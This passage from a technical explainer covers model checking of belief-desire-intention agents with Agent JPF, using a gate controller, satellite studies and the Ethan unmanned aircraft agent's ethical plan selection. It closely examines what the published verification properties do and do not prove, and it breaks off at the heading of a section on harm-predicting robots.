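AJPF's language cannot express axioms 4 and 5, the introspection axioms, because they place one B inside another. The program itself has a limited form of introspection, since its rules and guards can test whether a belief is absent, as the search robot's do. But a property cannot express that the robot believes it lacks a belief, or that it believes something will eventually happen.

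The same restriction excludes beliefs about other agents' beliefs, which some formal languages for agents allow. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* explains that in the language of agent-oriented programming, a paradigm Yoav Shoham proposed in 1993, one agent's belief at time 3 can be about what another agent will believe at time 10. Fisher and Dennis give an example of a requirement that existing checkers do not fully support: if a shopper believes, with a probability above 0.75, that the assistant will want to sell him shoes, he intends to leave the shop within five seconds. This combines probability, a deadline and another agent's future goal. Fisher and Dennis add that many requirements are logically simple and need no nesting.

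But some ethical requirements do seem to need it. To deceive a patient, a care robot has to make the patient believe something that the robot itself does not. An engineer could store the patient's belief as an ordinary fact, such as *patient_believes_door_locked*, but AJPF would treat it as a label with no internal structure, so the engineer would have to write every rule relating it to the robot's own beliefs.

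AJPF can evaluate B by running the agent's own code. The procedure that determines whether B(*uav*, *brakes_failed*) is true in a property also determines whether a plan with that condition in its guard is available, so the property refers to the same belief the agent acts on. With a possible-worlds semantics, the engineer would first have to specify which worlds the agent considers possible, and then show that this specification matches the program.

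### Properties about ethical concerns

Ethan also records ethical violations in the belief base. The stored fact *concern(c)* means that the agent's currently selected plan violates concern *c*. So □B(*uav*, *concern(people)*) means that at every checkpoint the agent believes its selected plan endangers people, not that the aircraft always keeps people's safety in mind, as the name might suggest. Nobody would want to prove this property, and it is false if the agent lacks that belief at even one checkpoint, such as during uneventful taxiing.

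The table lists this formula alongside more useful ones. Two of the refuting runs come from the brake-failure scenario, in which turning left risks hitting the runway lights and turning right risks hitting the airport worker.

| Form | Plain reading | A run that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| □B(*uav*, *concern(c)*) | The agent always believes that its selected plan violates *c*. | The aircraft taxis normally, and its plan violates nothing. |
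| □¬B(*uav*, *concern(c)*) | The agent never selects a plan that it believes violates *c*. | *c* is damage to airport hardware. The brakes fail, and the agent turns left towards the lights. |
| □(B(*uav*, *concern(c)*) → …) | Whenever the agent believes that its plan violates *c*, a stated justification holds, such as the lack of a better plan. | A bug makes the agent turn right towards the worker when it could have turned left. |
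| □(B(*uav*, *p*) → ◇A(*uav*, *act*)) | Whenever the agent believes *p*, then or later its most recent action is *act*. | The agent believes an intruder is ahead, asks for a route and waits forever without turning. |
| ◇B(*rover*, *at_goal*) | The rover eventually believes that it has arrived. | New obstacles keep diverting the rover to other waypoints. |

Luckcuck and colleagues suggest a property like the last one for their inspection rover. A rover with a faulty position sensor could satisfy it without reaching its destination.

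The second form, □¬B(*uav*, *concern(c)*), suits a hard prohibition. Ethan's concerns are soft constraints, so the form will often fail even when the agent works as designed. If the left turn were blocked, the policy would send the aircraft right, towards the worker, and □¬B(*uav*, *concern(people)*) would be false. The counterexample would show the engineer a situation in which the agent cannot keep everyone safe, not a bug in its reasoning. The form also covers only violations that the agent recognises. If the planner fails to mark a plan as dangerous, the agent never stores the concern, and the property holds.

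The conditional form, □(B(*uav*, *concern(c)*) → …), matches the ethical policy better because it allows a violation that the agent can justify. Fisher and Dennis state the requirement in words: the agent may violate a concern only if every other available choice violates one at least as severe. AJPF's grammar has no expression for "every other available choice", so the engineer has to name the alternatives in a particular scenario or refer to a belief in which the program has already summarised them.

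Neither form requires the agent to do anything. An agent that never selects a plan never stores a concern, so it satisfies both. To require action, an engineer needs a formula with ◇, and the choice of operator after the ◇ matters. For the search robot, Dennis and colleagues use the example

B(*found_human*) → ◇(B(*is_free*) ∨ I(*make_free*))

which means that if the robot believes it has found a trapped person, then eventually it either believes the person is free or intends to free them. Since I requires only a goal and a selected plan, a robot that chose a rescue plan and never got past the first step would satisfy it.

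A is stricter, but it has a trap of its own. It refers to the last action that changed the environment, and it stays true until another action replaces that one. Suppose an aircraft turns right to follow its route, and an intruder then appears ahead. A(*uav*, *turn_right*) is already true, and ◇ includes the present moment, so the earlier turn satisfies

□(B(*uav*, *intruder*) → ◇A(*uav*, *turn_right*))

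even if the aircraft then flies straight at the intruder. One remedy is for the avoidance plan to store a new belief when it turns for a particular intruder, and for the property to require that belief instead.

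## How the checker covers every run

AJPF looks for a run that violates a property by negating the property and searching the agent's runs for one that satisfies the negation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey on specifying and verifying agents built on language models, describes this method as the basis of established model checkers such as SPIN and NuSMV.

### A gate with one sensor

As a toy example, take an agent that controls an automatic gate. Its sensor reports whether a person is in the gateway, and its one ethical concern is not to close the gate on people. In each reasoning cycle, the agent reads the sensor, updates its belief *person*, and follows these rules:

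- if it is waiting and does not believe *person*, it selects the plan *close*;
- if it is waiting and believes *person*, it keeps waiting;
- if it has already selected *close*, it keeps that plan, whatever the sensor reports.

Whenever the agent believes *person* while its plan is *close*, it stores *concern(people)*. The program has a bug, because the agent ignores anyone who steps into the gateway after the gate has begun to close. The agent has four possible states:

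| State | Plan | Beliefs | Next state if the sensor reports nobody | Next state if it reports a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | wait | none | Closing | Waiting |
| Waiting | wait | *person* | Closing | Waiting |
| Closing | close | none | Closing | Danger |
| Danger | close | *person*, *concern(people)* | Closing | Danger |

The engineer wants to prove □¬B(*gate*, *concern(people)*), which means that the agent never selects a plan it believes endangers people. The negation is ◇B(*gate*, *concern(people)*), which means that the agent selects such a plan at some point.

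### From the property to an automaton

AJPF turns the negated property into a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often while reading the run. An ordinary finite automaton wouldn't work here because it accepts a sequence only if it is in an accepting state when the sequence ends, and a run of the gate never ends.

For the gate, the automaton needs two states, *clear* and *violated*. It begins in *clear* and stays there as long as the agent does not believe *concern(people)*. As soon as the agent believes it, the automaton moves to *violated*, its accepting state, and remains there.

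AJPF then combines the agent and the automaton into a product automaton, whose states each pair an agent state with an automaton state. If a loop through an accepting state is reachable from the start, some run of the agent satisfies the negated property. For the gate, only five pairs are reachable: Start, Waiting and Closing, each with *clear*, and Danger and Closing, each with *violated*. The pair of Danger and *violated* leads back to itself if the sensor keeps reporting a person. AJPF would therefore return a counterexample in which the sensor reports nobody, the gate begins to close, and somebody steps in.

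Suppose the programmer changes the last rule so that the agent goes back to waiting whenever it believes *person*. Danger is no longer reachable, and the product shrinks to three pairs, all with *clear*. There is no accepting loop, so the property holds on every run.

### Executing the program and reading its beliefs

AJPF finds the states by running the program in Java PathFinder (JPF), rather than being given them in a table like the one above. JPF has its own version of the Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs. The agent, the interpreter for its language and the simulated environment all run on this machine. When the program makes a random choice, such as whether the gate's sensor reports a person, JPF saves the current state and follows one option. It later returns to the saved state and follows the other.

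JPF also compares each new state with those it has already visited, so that it explores each state only once. Dennis, Fisher and Webster point out in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* that this requires care with the program's data structures. Sets of beliefs, for example, need a standard form, or JPF could treat the same beliefs in a different order as a new state. The number of states must also be finite. If the gate agent counted its sensor readings, it would enter a new state in every cycle, and the search would never end.

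A second component, called a listener, monitors the execution from an ordinary Java virtual machine. It records the number that JPF gives each state and the steps between states, and searches the resulting graph for accepting loops. Before the search, AJPF lists the atomic statements in the property. The gate's property has only one, B(*gate*, *concern(people)*). After each reasoning step, AJPF checks whether this statement is true in the agent's belief base and stores the result. The listener labels the state with this result, not with the full belief base.

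Dennis and colleagues explain that the listener reads the stored answers when JPF registers a transition, which typically happens at a random choice or when more than one agent could act next. An "always" property is checked only at these points, so the listener could miss a brief violation if several reasoning cycles pass between them. Reading the sensor in every cycle, as the gate agent does, avoids the problem because each reading is a choice.

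*Model Checking AORTA* notes that AJPF builds the product while it executes the program. AJPF therefore does not have to generate all the agent's states before looking for a violation. It can also drop a branch once the automaton has no possible move, because no continuation of that branch can violate the property.

### Replacing the world with random inputs

The random choice in the gate program stands in for both the sensor and the person. Similarly, a verification environment for a larger agent replaces the sensors and the outside world with a component that can deliver any combination of percepts the engineer has listed. Because JPF explores every outcome of a random choice, a few lines of code that pick percepts at random are enough for AJPF to check the agent's response to every combination.

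The engineer first has to find out which inputs the agent can receive. In the satellite study in *Practical Verification*, Dennis and colleagues found these in the code of an intermediate layer that turned measurements into beliefs. For example, the agent could believe that it was close to a position, that it had a plan for reaching a position, or that a thruster was broken. A satellite agent might also receive messages, so the researchers searched the other agents' programs for messages they could send. They did this by hand and suggested automating it so that engineers do not overlook an input.

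With *n* yes-or-no percepts, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations at each step. Three percepts *a*, *b* and *c* give eight: none, *a*, *b*, *c*, *ab*, *ac*, *bc* and *abc*. Ten percepts give 1,024. Over five steps, three percepts give 8⁵ = 32,768 possible input sequences, and ten give about 1.1 quadrillion.

Many sequences lead to the same state, so JPF does not need to follow each one separately. Even so, an agent that only stored its ten latest percepts would have 1,024 possible belief bases, each with 1,024 possible successors. That makes about a million steps to explore, compared with 64 for an agent with three percepts. Plans, goals and other agents multiply the number further. This growth is known as state-space explosion.

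The satellites had eight possible positions and three thrusters. If closeness to each position, a plan for each position and a fault in each thruster were separate yes-or-no percepts, the 19 percepts would have 524,288 combinations, even without the fuel lines. Dennis and colleagues therefore allowed only a few of these inputs in each check and listed those inputs with the results.

They also had the environment supply new percepts and messages only when the agent acted, a simplification that assumes reasoning takes no time. A real thruster can fail while the agent is still working out its next step, and these checks do not cover that case.

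The design of the agent can reduce the number of states too. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, had their aircraft agent poll its subsystems one at a time, so that it would not face every kind of information at once. They also compared two kinds of environment. An implicit environment contains only the sensor reports, such as an alert that the aircraft may come within 500 feet of something. This was enough to check that the agent responds to the alert by switching to its avoidance phase. To check that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet from an intruder, they needed a more explicit environment that included distance and time.

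### "Never" and "eventually" with unrestricted inputs

An unrestricted environment produces every input sequence that could occur in the real world, as long as the engineer has listed all the inputs and allowed them to change at the right moments. It also produces many that would never occur. If no sequence makes the repaired gate agent store *concern(people)*, no realistic sequence does either. The engineer can therefore prove this "never" property without knowing how people behave around gates.

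Extra sequences can still cause false alarms. In a cruise-control example, Dennis and colleagues let the environment report that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. They note that a counterexample that depended on this could still be relevant, because a faulty sensor could send such a contradictory report. Unusual combinations also helped them find errors in the satellite program. For example, the agent had no suitable plan if it learned of a newly broken thruster after aborting a manoeuvre. Simulation and testing had not exposed these gaps, and they added plans to close them.

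Proofs of "eventually" properties carry over to the real world for the same reason, but they rarely succeed when inputs are unrestricted. Suppose the repaired gate agent stores *closing* whenever its plan is *close*, and the engineer tries to prove ◇B(*gate*, *closing*). AJPF would return a run in which the sensor reports a person in every cycle forever, so the agent stays in Waiting. Nothing is wrong with the program, since the agent should not close the gate on somebody. The counterexample is unrealistic unless the sensor is stuck, because people eventually move on.

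To rule out that run, the engineer can assume that the sensor reports an empty gateway again and again:

□◇¬B(*gate*, *person*) → ◇B(*gate*, *closing*)

This property holds because a single report of an empty gateway is enough for the agent to select *close*. But if the gate needed two clear readings in a row to shut completely, the same assumption would not guarantee that it ever shut. The sensor could alternate between the two reports, and the agent would repeatedly start to close the gate and then go back to waiting.

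### What assumptions save and what they cost

An engineer can put an assumption in the verification environment, by leaving out some inputs or sequences, or in the property itself, as the "if" part of an implication like the one in the last formula. Dennis and colleagues prefer to write assumptions about how the world behaves into the property, where readers can see them without inspecting the environment's code.

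An assumption can prune the search whether it is built into the environment or written into the property. If the environment never reports a broken thruster, JPF never executes the agent's repair plans. If the assumption is in the property, AJPF can abandon a branch once the assumption has definitely failed on it. But each assumption added to the property makes the formula longer, and the Büchi automaton can grow quickly. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that a satellite would reach its position if all thruster faults were repairable. Constructing the automaton with conditions for all three thrusters would have taken too long, so they wrote the conditions for one thruster into the property and used an environment in which the other two never failed.

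An unrealistic input makes the engineer spend time studying a counterexample, but a false assumption can hide a real fault. When checking the original gate program, which contains the bug, the engineer might assume that nobody enters the gateway once the gate has begun to close. If the environment enforces this assumption, the step from Closing to Danger disappears. AJPF then explores three states and reports that the agent never stores *concern(people)*. A person who entered while the gate was closing would expose both the bug and the false assumption.

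Assumptions can also contradict each other or the program. If A is false on every run, "if A then B" is true for any B, which is known as vacuous truth. For instance, the repaired gate cannot begin to close if the sensor reports a person in every cycle, so an engineer who assumed that both happen could prove anything about the gate. To check for this, the engineer can use AJPF to try to prove ¬A. If AJPF returns a counterexample, A is true on that run, so the assumption is at least possible.

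Researchers can add other assumptions after model checking. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to show that if the search robot in a three-by-three grid never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares. They then assumed that the robot's sensors and motors worked and that the person stayed still, and used an automatic theorem prover to derive that the robot would find the person. The derivation fails without the assumption that the person stays still, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot is not in.

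AJPF checked teams in a similar way, verifying separately that the searcher would report a person it had found and that the lifting robot would respond to such a report. If messages arrive, these results imply that the two robots cooperate as intended. Checking the robots separately avoids having to explore every combination of their states.

### Measured times and state counts

The satellite study has the most detailed measurements. The states in the table are those of the product automaton, and the times are from a dual-core 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory. If *n* percepts or messages could vary, there are 2ⁿ combinations.

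| Property | Varying inputs | Combinations | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite reaches its position, no thruster faults | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| Satellite reaches its position, one thruster may fail but is repairable | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Satellite reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken, all three may fail | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader eventually believes four satellites are in line | 4 | 16 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
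| Leader never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 4 | 16 | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Leader always gets from a square formation to a line | 4 | 16 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

In the table, "reaches" and "gets" describe what the agents believe. The "eventually" properties depend on assumptions, such as that planning succeeds or that the other satellites respond.

Allowing all three thrusters to fail increased the state count about 500-fold compared with the check without faults. The size of the product depends on the agent's program and the property as well as the number of combinations, so the state counts of four checks with 16 combinations each ranged from 1,381 to 3,333.

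Checking time does not rise steadily with the number of states either. The line-formation check covered fewer states than the check for double positions but took much longer. Dennis and colleagues attribute such differences to the time needed to generate each new state, which is longer when the agent does a lot of Prolog-style reasoning. Dividing states by time gives a rate of about one to seven product states per second for AJPF in these checks. A faster computer would shorten the checks, but the number of input combinations would still grow exponentially. The Liverpool group's check of the aircraft agent's ethical choices involved only 54 states, fewer than every satellite check except the simplest.

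### Exporting the model

AJPF spends much of this time running Java code to generate the agent's states, and it repeats the work for every property. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which deals with another agent language, also notes that the framework explores the whole state space for each property. Dennis and colleagues therefore adapted AJPF to save the graph of states and pass it to another model checker. They took the idea from Hunter and colleagues, who had used JPF to build models of programs in the agent language Brahms.

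In an exported model, each state is a number together with the truth values of the chosen statements. For the gate, Danger might become "state 3, *concern(people)* true". SPIN can then check several properties without executing the agent again. But the engineer has to choose the statements before AJPF generates the model. If a later property mentions a belief that wasn't chosen, AJPF has to generate the model again.

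Exporting a model may not make a single check faster, because AJPF still has to generate the states and cannot skip branches that are irrelevant to a particular property during the export. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (2013), an earlier version of the work, Dennis and colleagues claimed that exporting "improves" efficiency. The later article says "potentially improves", with gains expected mainly when engineers reuse a model for several properties.

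Exporting also reduces the dependence on AJPF's own search algorithm. Dennis and colleagues tested that algorithm against known pitfalls, but they say there is much weaker assurance that it is correct than there is for SPIN's, which developers have refined over many years. They also argue that exporting the graph takes the check little further from the program itself, because AJPF's search already worked on an automatically generated graph.

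The other main target is PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. AJPF alone treats each sensor report only as possible, while PRISM can account for its probability. Suppose the gate's sensor reports a person with probability 0.1 at each reading, independently of earlier readings. The original, faulty agent stores *concern(people)* within two readings only if the sensor reports nobody and then a person, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Dennis and colleagues similarly wanted to know how likely a robot was to drop a table leg while handing it to a person, given what is known about the sensors and people's behaviour. The Liverpool group's work on robots that predict harm also produced a probability, 0.71875, instead of a yes or no.

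Newer work still uses both program model checking and the underlying automata method. *Safe-ROS* (2025) applies AJPF to a BDI agent that monitors safety in an autonomous robot, so the checker analyses only the program of this dedicated agent instead of the whole robot. For agents based on language models, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes two kinds of verification system. One builds a graph of states from the agent's plans. The other defines the graph in advance and treats the language model as a source of unpredictable choices. In the second approach, the checker explores the language model's possible outputs without analysing how it produces them, much as it does with the gate's sensor.

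## Proving that an aircraft agent picks the least unethical plan

In 2013, Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to check how the Ethan aircraft agent chooses between plans when another aircraft flies at it and does not give way. They proved four properties and summarized them as showing that whenever the agent's plan violates a concern, every other available plan violates one at least as grave. Working through this small example by hand shows that the four properties fall slightly short of proving that the agent follows its ethical policy.

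### The intruder scenario

This scenario extends the earlier example of a cruising aircraft that meets another head-on. The intruder does not take the expected evasive action, perhaps because it is malicious or its pilot is badly trained.

The agent's only plan for avoiding a collision is to turn right, as the Rules of the Air require. After the turn, the sensor still reports the intruder, so the plan has failed. The agent can't use it again for the same goal, so it requests more plans from the planner.

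Four ethical concerns apply during avoidance:

- *φ*₁, do not break the rule to turn right: rank 2;
- *φ*₂, do not break the rule to stay above 500 feet: rank 2;
- *φ*₃, do not collide with objects on the ground: rank 3;
- *φ*₄, do not collide with aircraft: rank 4.

The policy thus includes two legal rules, but it treats breaking them as less grave than any collision. The planner returns three plans:

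| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | *φ*₁ | 2 |
| Return to base | *φ*₄ | 4 |
| Emergency landing | *φ*₂, *φ*₃, *φ*₄ | 2, 3, 4 |

Under the plan order, which compares the gravest violations first, turning left is the best plan and the emergency landing is the worst. In Dennis and colleagues' scenario, the agent turns left, the intruder matches the turn, and the agent then returns to base, which works. The planner's annotations are debatable. For example, the planner does not mark the left turn as risking a collision with an aircraft, although the intruder is still approaching.

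For the check, the researchers allowed the intruder to appear or disappear at any point. The agent's current plan succeeds if the intruder disappears; otherwise it fails and the agent moves on to another. AJPF therefore covered runs in which each plan works and runs in which it does not. The plans and their annotations were the same on every run, so a correct agent always tries the plans in the same order, and the runs differ in how many plans it needs. The paper, however, describes the check as covering every order in which the agent might attempt the plans.

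### The beliefs and rules added for the check

AJPF's property language has no operator for ethical violations or for the plans that an agent could have selected instead. Dennis and colleagues therefore changed Ethan's reasoning cycle so that it stores this information in the belief base, as four kinds of fact:

- *concern(c)*: the selected plan violates concern *c*;
- *applicable(p)*: plan *p* can be used in the current situation;
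- *already_tried(p)*: the agent has already tried plan *p* for the current goal;
- *ethics_of(p, c)*: plan *p* violates concern *c*.

They also gave the agent belief rules for deriving *others_violate(L)*, where *L* is a list of concerns. This belief is true if every untried plan violates at least one concern in *L*. With the notation slightly simplified, the main rules are

`others_violate(L) :- not untried_plan_not_violates(L)`

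`untried_plan_not_violates(L) :- untried_plan(P), not an_ethic_in(P, L)`

`untried_plan(P) :- applicable(P), not already_tried(P)`

Two more rules define *an_ethic_in(P, L)*, which is true if plan P violates some concern in list L. They check the concerns one at a time for a matching *ethics_of* fact.

The double negative is needed because a rule in this style can check whether some plan has a feature, but can't directly check whether all plans have it. The rules therefore check for an untried plan that violates nothing in *L*. If there is no such plan, every untried plan violates something in *L*.

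The rules have to exclude plans the agent has already tried. Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft, while turning left would only break a traffic rule. If the left turn still counted as an option after failing, the agent would seem to have passed over a better plan. The same applies to the original right turn, which violates nothing.

### The four properties along one run

Leaving out the agent's name, since all the beliefs are those of the aircraft agent, the properties are

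□(B *concern(φ₁)* → B *others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄])*)

□(B *concern(φ₂)* → B *others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄])*)

□(B *concern(φ₃)* → B *others_violate([φ₃, φ₄])*)

□(B *concern(φ₄)* → B *others_violate([φ₄])*)

Property *φ*₄, for instance, means that whenever the agent believes its selected plan risks a collision with an aircraft, it believes that every untried plan risks one too.

AJPF found no violations. Each check explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a 3.06 GHz iMac with 4 GB of memory, so the whole set took about a minute and a half.

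The longest sequence of choices arises when every plan fails in turn:

| Selected plan | Stored concerns | Untried plans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | none | none yet from the planner | No property has anything to check. |
| Turn left | *φ*₁ | return to base, emergency landing | The *φ*₁ property holds, because both untried plans violate *φ*₄. |
| Return to base | *φ*₄ | emergency landing | The *φ*₄ property holds, because the landing also violates *φ*₄. |
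| Emergency landing | *φ*₂, *φ*₃, *φ*₄ | none | The properties for *φ*₂, *φ*₃ and *φ*₄ hold, because no plan is left to compare. |

The results would be the same if AJPF read the beliefs just before the agent marked its selected plan as tried. The selected plan would then count as untried, but it violates the concern that the property is about, and that concern is always on the list.

### Properties that hold with nothing to check

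In the last row of the table, *others_violate(L)* is true for any list, even an empty one. It means that every untried plan violates a concern in *L*, which is vacuously true because there are no untried plans. This is the right result, because an agent with no other plan has not passed over a better one.

The *φ*₂ and *φ*₃ properties test little in this experiment. Only the emergency landing violates *φ*₂ or *φ*₃, and a correct agent lands only after everything else has failed, so no alternative is left to compare with the landing. The two properties would still catch some faults. If the agent tried to land first, both would be false, because the left turn would still be untried and it violates only *φ*₁.

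A property can also hold because its "if" part never becomes true. If a mistake in the verification environment made the intruder disappear after every right turn, the agent would never need the planner or store a concern. All four properties would hold, although AJPF would not have examined any ethical choices. A spelling mistake could have the same effect. If the property refers to *concern(collide_aircraft)* and the program stores *concern(collideAircraft)*, the "if" part is false in every state.

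An engineer can expose these cases with the kind of check already described for contradictory assumptions. Here, that means running a companion check for each concern,

□¬B *concern(φᵢ)*

and expecting it to fail. In the intruder scenario, AJPF should return a counterexample for every concern. For *φ*₁, it is a run in which the right turn fails. For *φ*₄, the left turn fails as well, and for *φ*₂ and *φ*₃ so does the return to base. If the faulty environment removed the intruder after every left turn, the companion check would fail for *φ*₁, as it should, but succeed for the other three. The engineer would then know that the agent never got past the left turn.

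These companion checks do not reveal the vacuous truth in the last row of the table, because the agent does store *φ*₂ and *φ*₃ there. A more specific check can use the empty list. No plan violates a concern in an empty list, so *others_violate([ ])* is true only if there are no untried plans. Provided that the agent marks a plan as tried as soon as it selects it, an engineer could try to prove

□(B *concern(φᵢ)* → B *others_violate([ ])*)

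This should fail for *φ*₁ and *φ*₄, because the agent has not yet tried the emergency landing when it turns left or returns to base. It should succeed for *φ*₂ and *φ*₃, which would confirm that their properties never compare the selected plan with another. Dennis and colleagues do not report checks of either kind.

### What the properties prove

Suppose the selected plan's gravest violation has rank *r*. The property for that concern requires every untried plan to violate at least one concern on the property's list, which contains only concerns of rank *r* or higher. The selected plan's gravest violation is therefore no graver than that of any untried plan.

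The properties prove nothing more about the order of the plans. If every untried plan has a violation of rank *r* or higher, the properties for the selected plan's lesser concerns hold automatically, because their lists also include those violations.

The *φ*₂ list leaves out *φ*₁, although the two concerns have the same rank. If one plan violated only *φ*₁ and another only *φ*₂, the policy would treat them as equally bad, yet an agent that tried the *φ*₂ plan first would fail the check. The omission does not affect the experiment, because the only plan there that violates *φ*₂ also violates *φ*₄. For other sets of plans, each list should contain every concern of the same rank as well as the more serious ones.

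The plan order is stricter than the properties because it compares lesser violations when the gravest ones are equal. Dennis and colleagues do not work through the consequences, which follow from the published formulas and annotations. A faulty agent might turn left and, when this fails, make an emergency landing although it could still return to base. It stores *φ*₂, *φ*₃ and *φ*₄. The only untried plan is the return to base, which violates *φ*₄, a formula on all three lists. Every property therefore holds, even though the agent has needlessly added the risk of hitting something on the ground.

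An agent could try the three plans in six orders. The four properties rule out the four orders that do not begin with the left turn. The other two both satisfy the properties, but only one follows the plan order: left turn, return to base, emergency landing.

### The low-fuel scenario

The same weakness appears in the low-fuel scenario. The fuel subsystem alerts the agent that fuel is low, and the agent tries to land but can't find a safe site. The planner then offers three unsafe ones. The published verification covers only the intruder scenario, but an engineer could write the same kind of property for the five concerns involved here. The table shows what would happen if the agent chose each site first.

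| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with ranks | Properties of this form | Plan order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) | all hold | wrong choice |
| Field with people | people (5), 500-foot rule (2) | one fails | wrong choice |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) | all hold | right choice |

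An agent that chose the field with people would violate the property for the rank-5 concern, because neither of the other sites endangers people. But an agent that chose the power lines would satisfy every property of this form, because its gravest violation has rank 4, the road also has a violation of rank 4, and the field with people has one of rank 5. It would pass even though it risked hitting objects on the ground and damaging itself when it could have used the road.

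Dennis and colleagues remark that "further similar properties" can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option. They do not list any, but it is possible to construct them. For the low-fuel scenario, one is

□((B *concern(infrastructure)* ∧ B *concern(ground)* ∧ ¬B *concern(people)*) → B *others_violate([people, ground])*)

where ∧ means "and". In words, if the selected plan puts infrastructure and objects on the ground at risk but not people, then every untried plan puts people or objects on the ground at risk. The agent that goes straight for the power lines fails this check, because landing on the road does neither. A correct agent chooses the power lines only after the road has failed. By then the only untried plan is the field with people, so the property holds.

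In general, each property specifies a concern that the selected plan violates and exactly which graver concerns, if any, the plan also violates. Every untried plan must then violate either the same concern or a graver one that the selected plan avoids. If each of *n* concerns has its own rank, covering every case takes 2ⁿ − 1 properties, which is 15 for four concerns and 31 for five.

The recipe needs an extra step when concerns share a rank, because the plan order then counts how many of them each plan violates. For example, if the selected plan violates *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ and nothing else, every untried plan must violate both of them or something graver. That takes two lists:

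B *others_violate([φ₁, φ₃, φ₄])* ∧ B *others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄])*

A shorter alternative would be a single belief rule that applies the whole plan order to check whether a better plan is untried. However, a programmer might make the same mistake in both the rule and the plan selection, and the check would then succeed because the errors matched.

### Varying the plans

The 2013 check kept the plans and their annotations fixed and varied only whether the plans succeeded. In her slides on the aircraft example, Dennis lists two further approaches, one that varied which plans were available and one that varied which concerns the plans violated.

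Dennis and Fisher describe the check with varying availability, which they attribute to the 2016 article. It uses an emergency landing with four possible sites, each annotated with the formal concern it violates:

- an empty field: none;
- an empty public road: do not damage property;
- a field with overhead power lines: do not damage property;
- a field with people: do not harm people.

AJPF considered all 15 combinations of these plans in which at least one is available, since the agent must always select a plan. In eight of them, the empty field is available and the agent should choose it. In six, it has to damage property, and in the remaining one, only the field with people is left. Dennis and Fisher checked, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

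In two of those six combinations, both the road and the power lines are available. Under the 2013 annotations, the road ranked above the power lines because the power lines had extra violations. Here the two sites violate only the same concern, so the policy ranks them equally and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. If the engineer wants the aircraft to prefer the road, the check will show whether it does, but a failure would mean that the annotations are too coarse, not that the program violates its policy.

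A property about named sites can also catch errors that *others_violate* misses. For example, an engineer could require that the agent never selects the power lines while the road is available and untried. The agent that went straight for the power lines would fail this check. Somebody has to decide the right answer in advance, as with a check that the aircraft turns left after a brake failure.

The approach that varied the violations used anonymous plans. AJPF explored every combination of concerns that the plans could violate and, according to Dennis, the group checked that the aircraft always selected the least unethical one. With three plans and four concerns, each plan could violate any of 16 sets of concerns, which gives 16³ = 4,096 combinations. This is the broadest test of the plan selection because it covers annotations that the scenario writers had not thought of. As with the intruder,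 what it proves depends on how the property defines "least unethical".

The claims became more careful over time. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues called their work preliminary and left open how well it would scale, but they wrote that "we can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices". In their 2016 article, they claimed that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The qualification is necessary because the agent compares only the plans it knows of and the violations recorded for them.

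### Beliefs that exist only for verification

Dennis and colleagues consider it undesirable that their method adds beliefs and belief rules purely for verification, because these can affect how the program runs. For example, if a programmer later wrote a plan triggered by *concern(people)*, the added beliefs would change the agent's behavior.

Before the aircraft flies, engineers must either leave in the code for the extra beliefs, which serves no purpose in flight, or remove it. Removing it weakens the main argument for program model checking, because the aircraft would no longer run exactly the program that AJPF checked. The reasoning cycle that selects Ethan's plan also records what the plan violates. If a bug corrupted that record, AJPF would check the choice against false information and might accept a bad plan.

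Dennis and colleagues mention a more expressive property language as one remedy, but consider it outside the scope of their research. With operators for the available plans and their violations, AJPF could read this information from the agent's plan library. Alternatively, since AJPF lets the designers of each agent language define B, they could have B(*uav*, *concern(c)*) look up the annotations of the selected plan, so that the agent would not have to store the fact.

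An engineer can also do without the belief rules, though not the stored facts, by writing the comparison into the property. Once the right turn has failed, the left turn is the only plan in the intruder scenario that does not violate *φ*₄. The *φ*₄ property then comes down to

□(B *concern(φ₄)* → (¬B *applicable(turn_left)* ∨ B *already_tried(turn_left)*))

In words, the agent risks a collision with an aircraft only if the left turn is unavailable or has already failed. This version is easier to read than the original, but the engineer must know the plans in advance, and the formula gets longer with each plan to be ruled out. An engineer who exports the model could write the same comparison in SPIN. Others can try such changes on the public version of Ethical Gwendolen, although Dennis's manual does not document it.

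The most thorough remedy is to design the agent so that it needs these beliefs to make decisions. Dennis and Fisher describe a later ethical governor for a robot that works this way. It stores the proposed tasks and their predicted outcomes as beliefs and uses them to compare the tasks. A property about those beliefs then refers to information the program uses in operation, so there is nothing to remove before the robot is switched on.

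## Verifying robots that predict harm

The aircraft agent relies on a planner to mark each plan with the concerns it violates, and in the prototype its designers wrote those marks by hand. A robot can also predict the likely harm itself. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot built at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that does this. Before choosing an action, it uses a component called a consequence engine to simulate its options and predict what would happen to itself and to people nearby. Winfield then worked with the Liverpool group to verify the engine's choices, and later those of a successor that ranks tasks by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

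### The consequence engine

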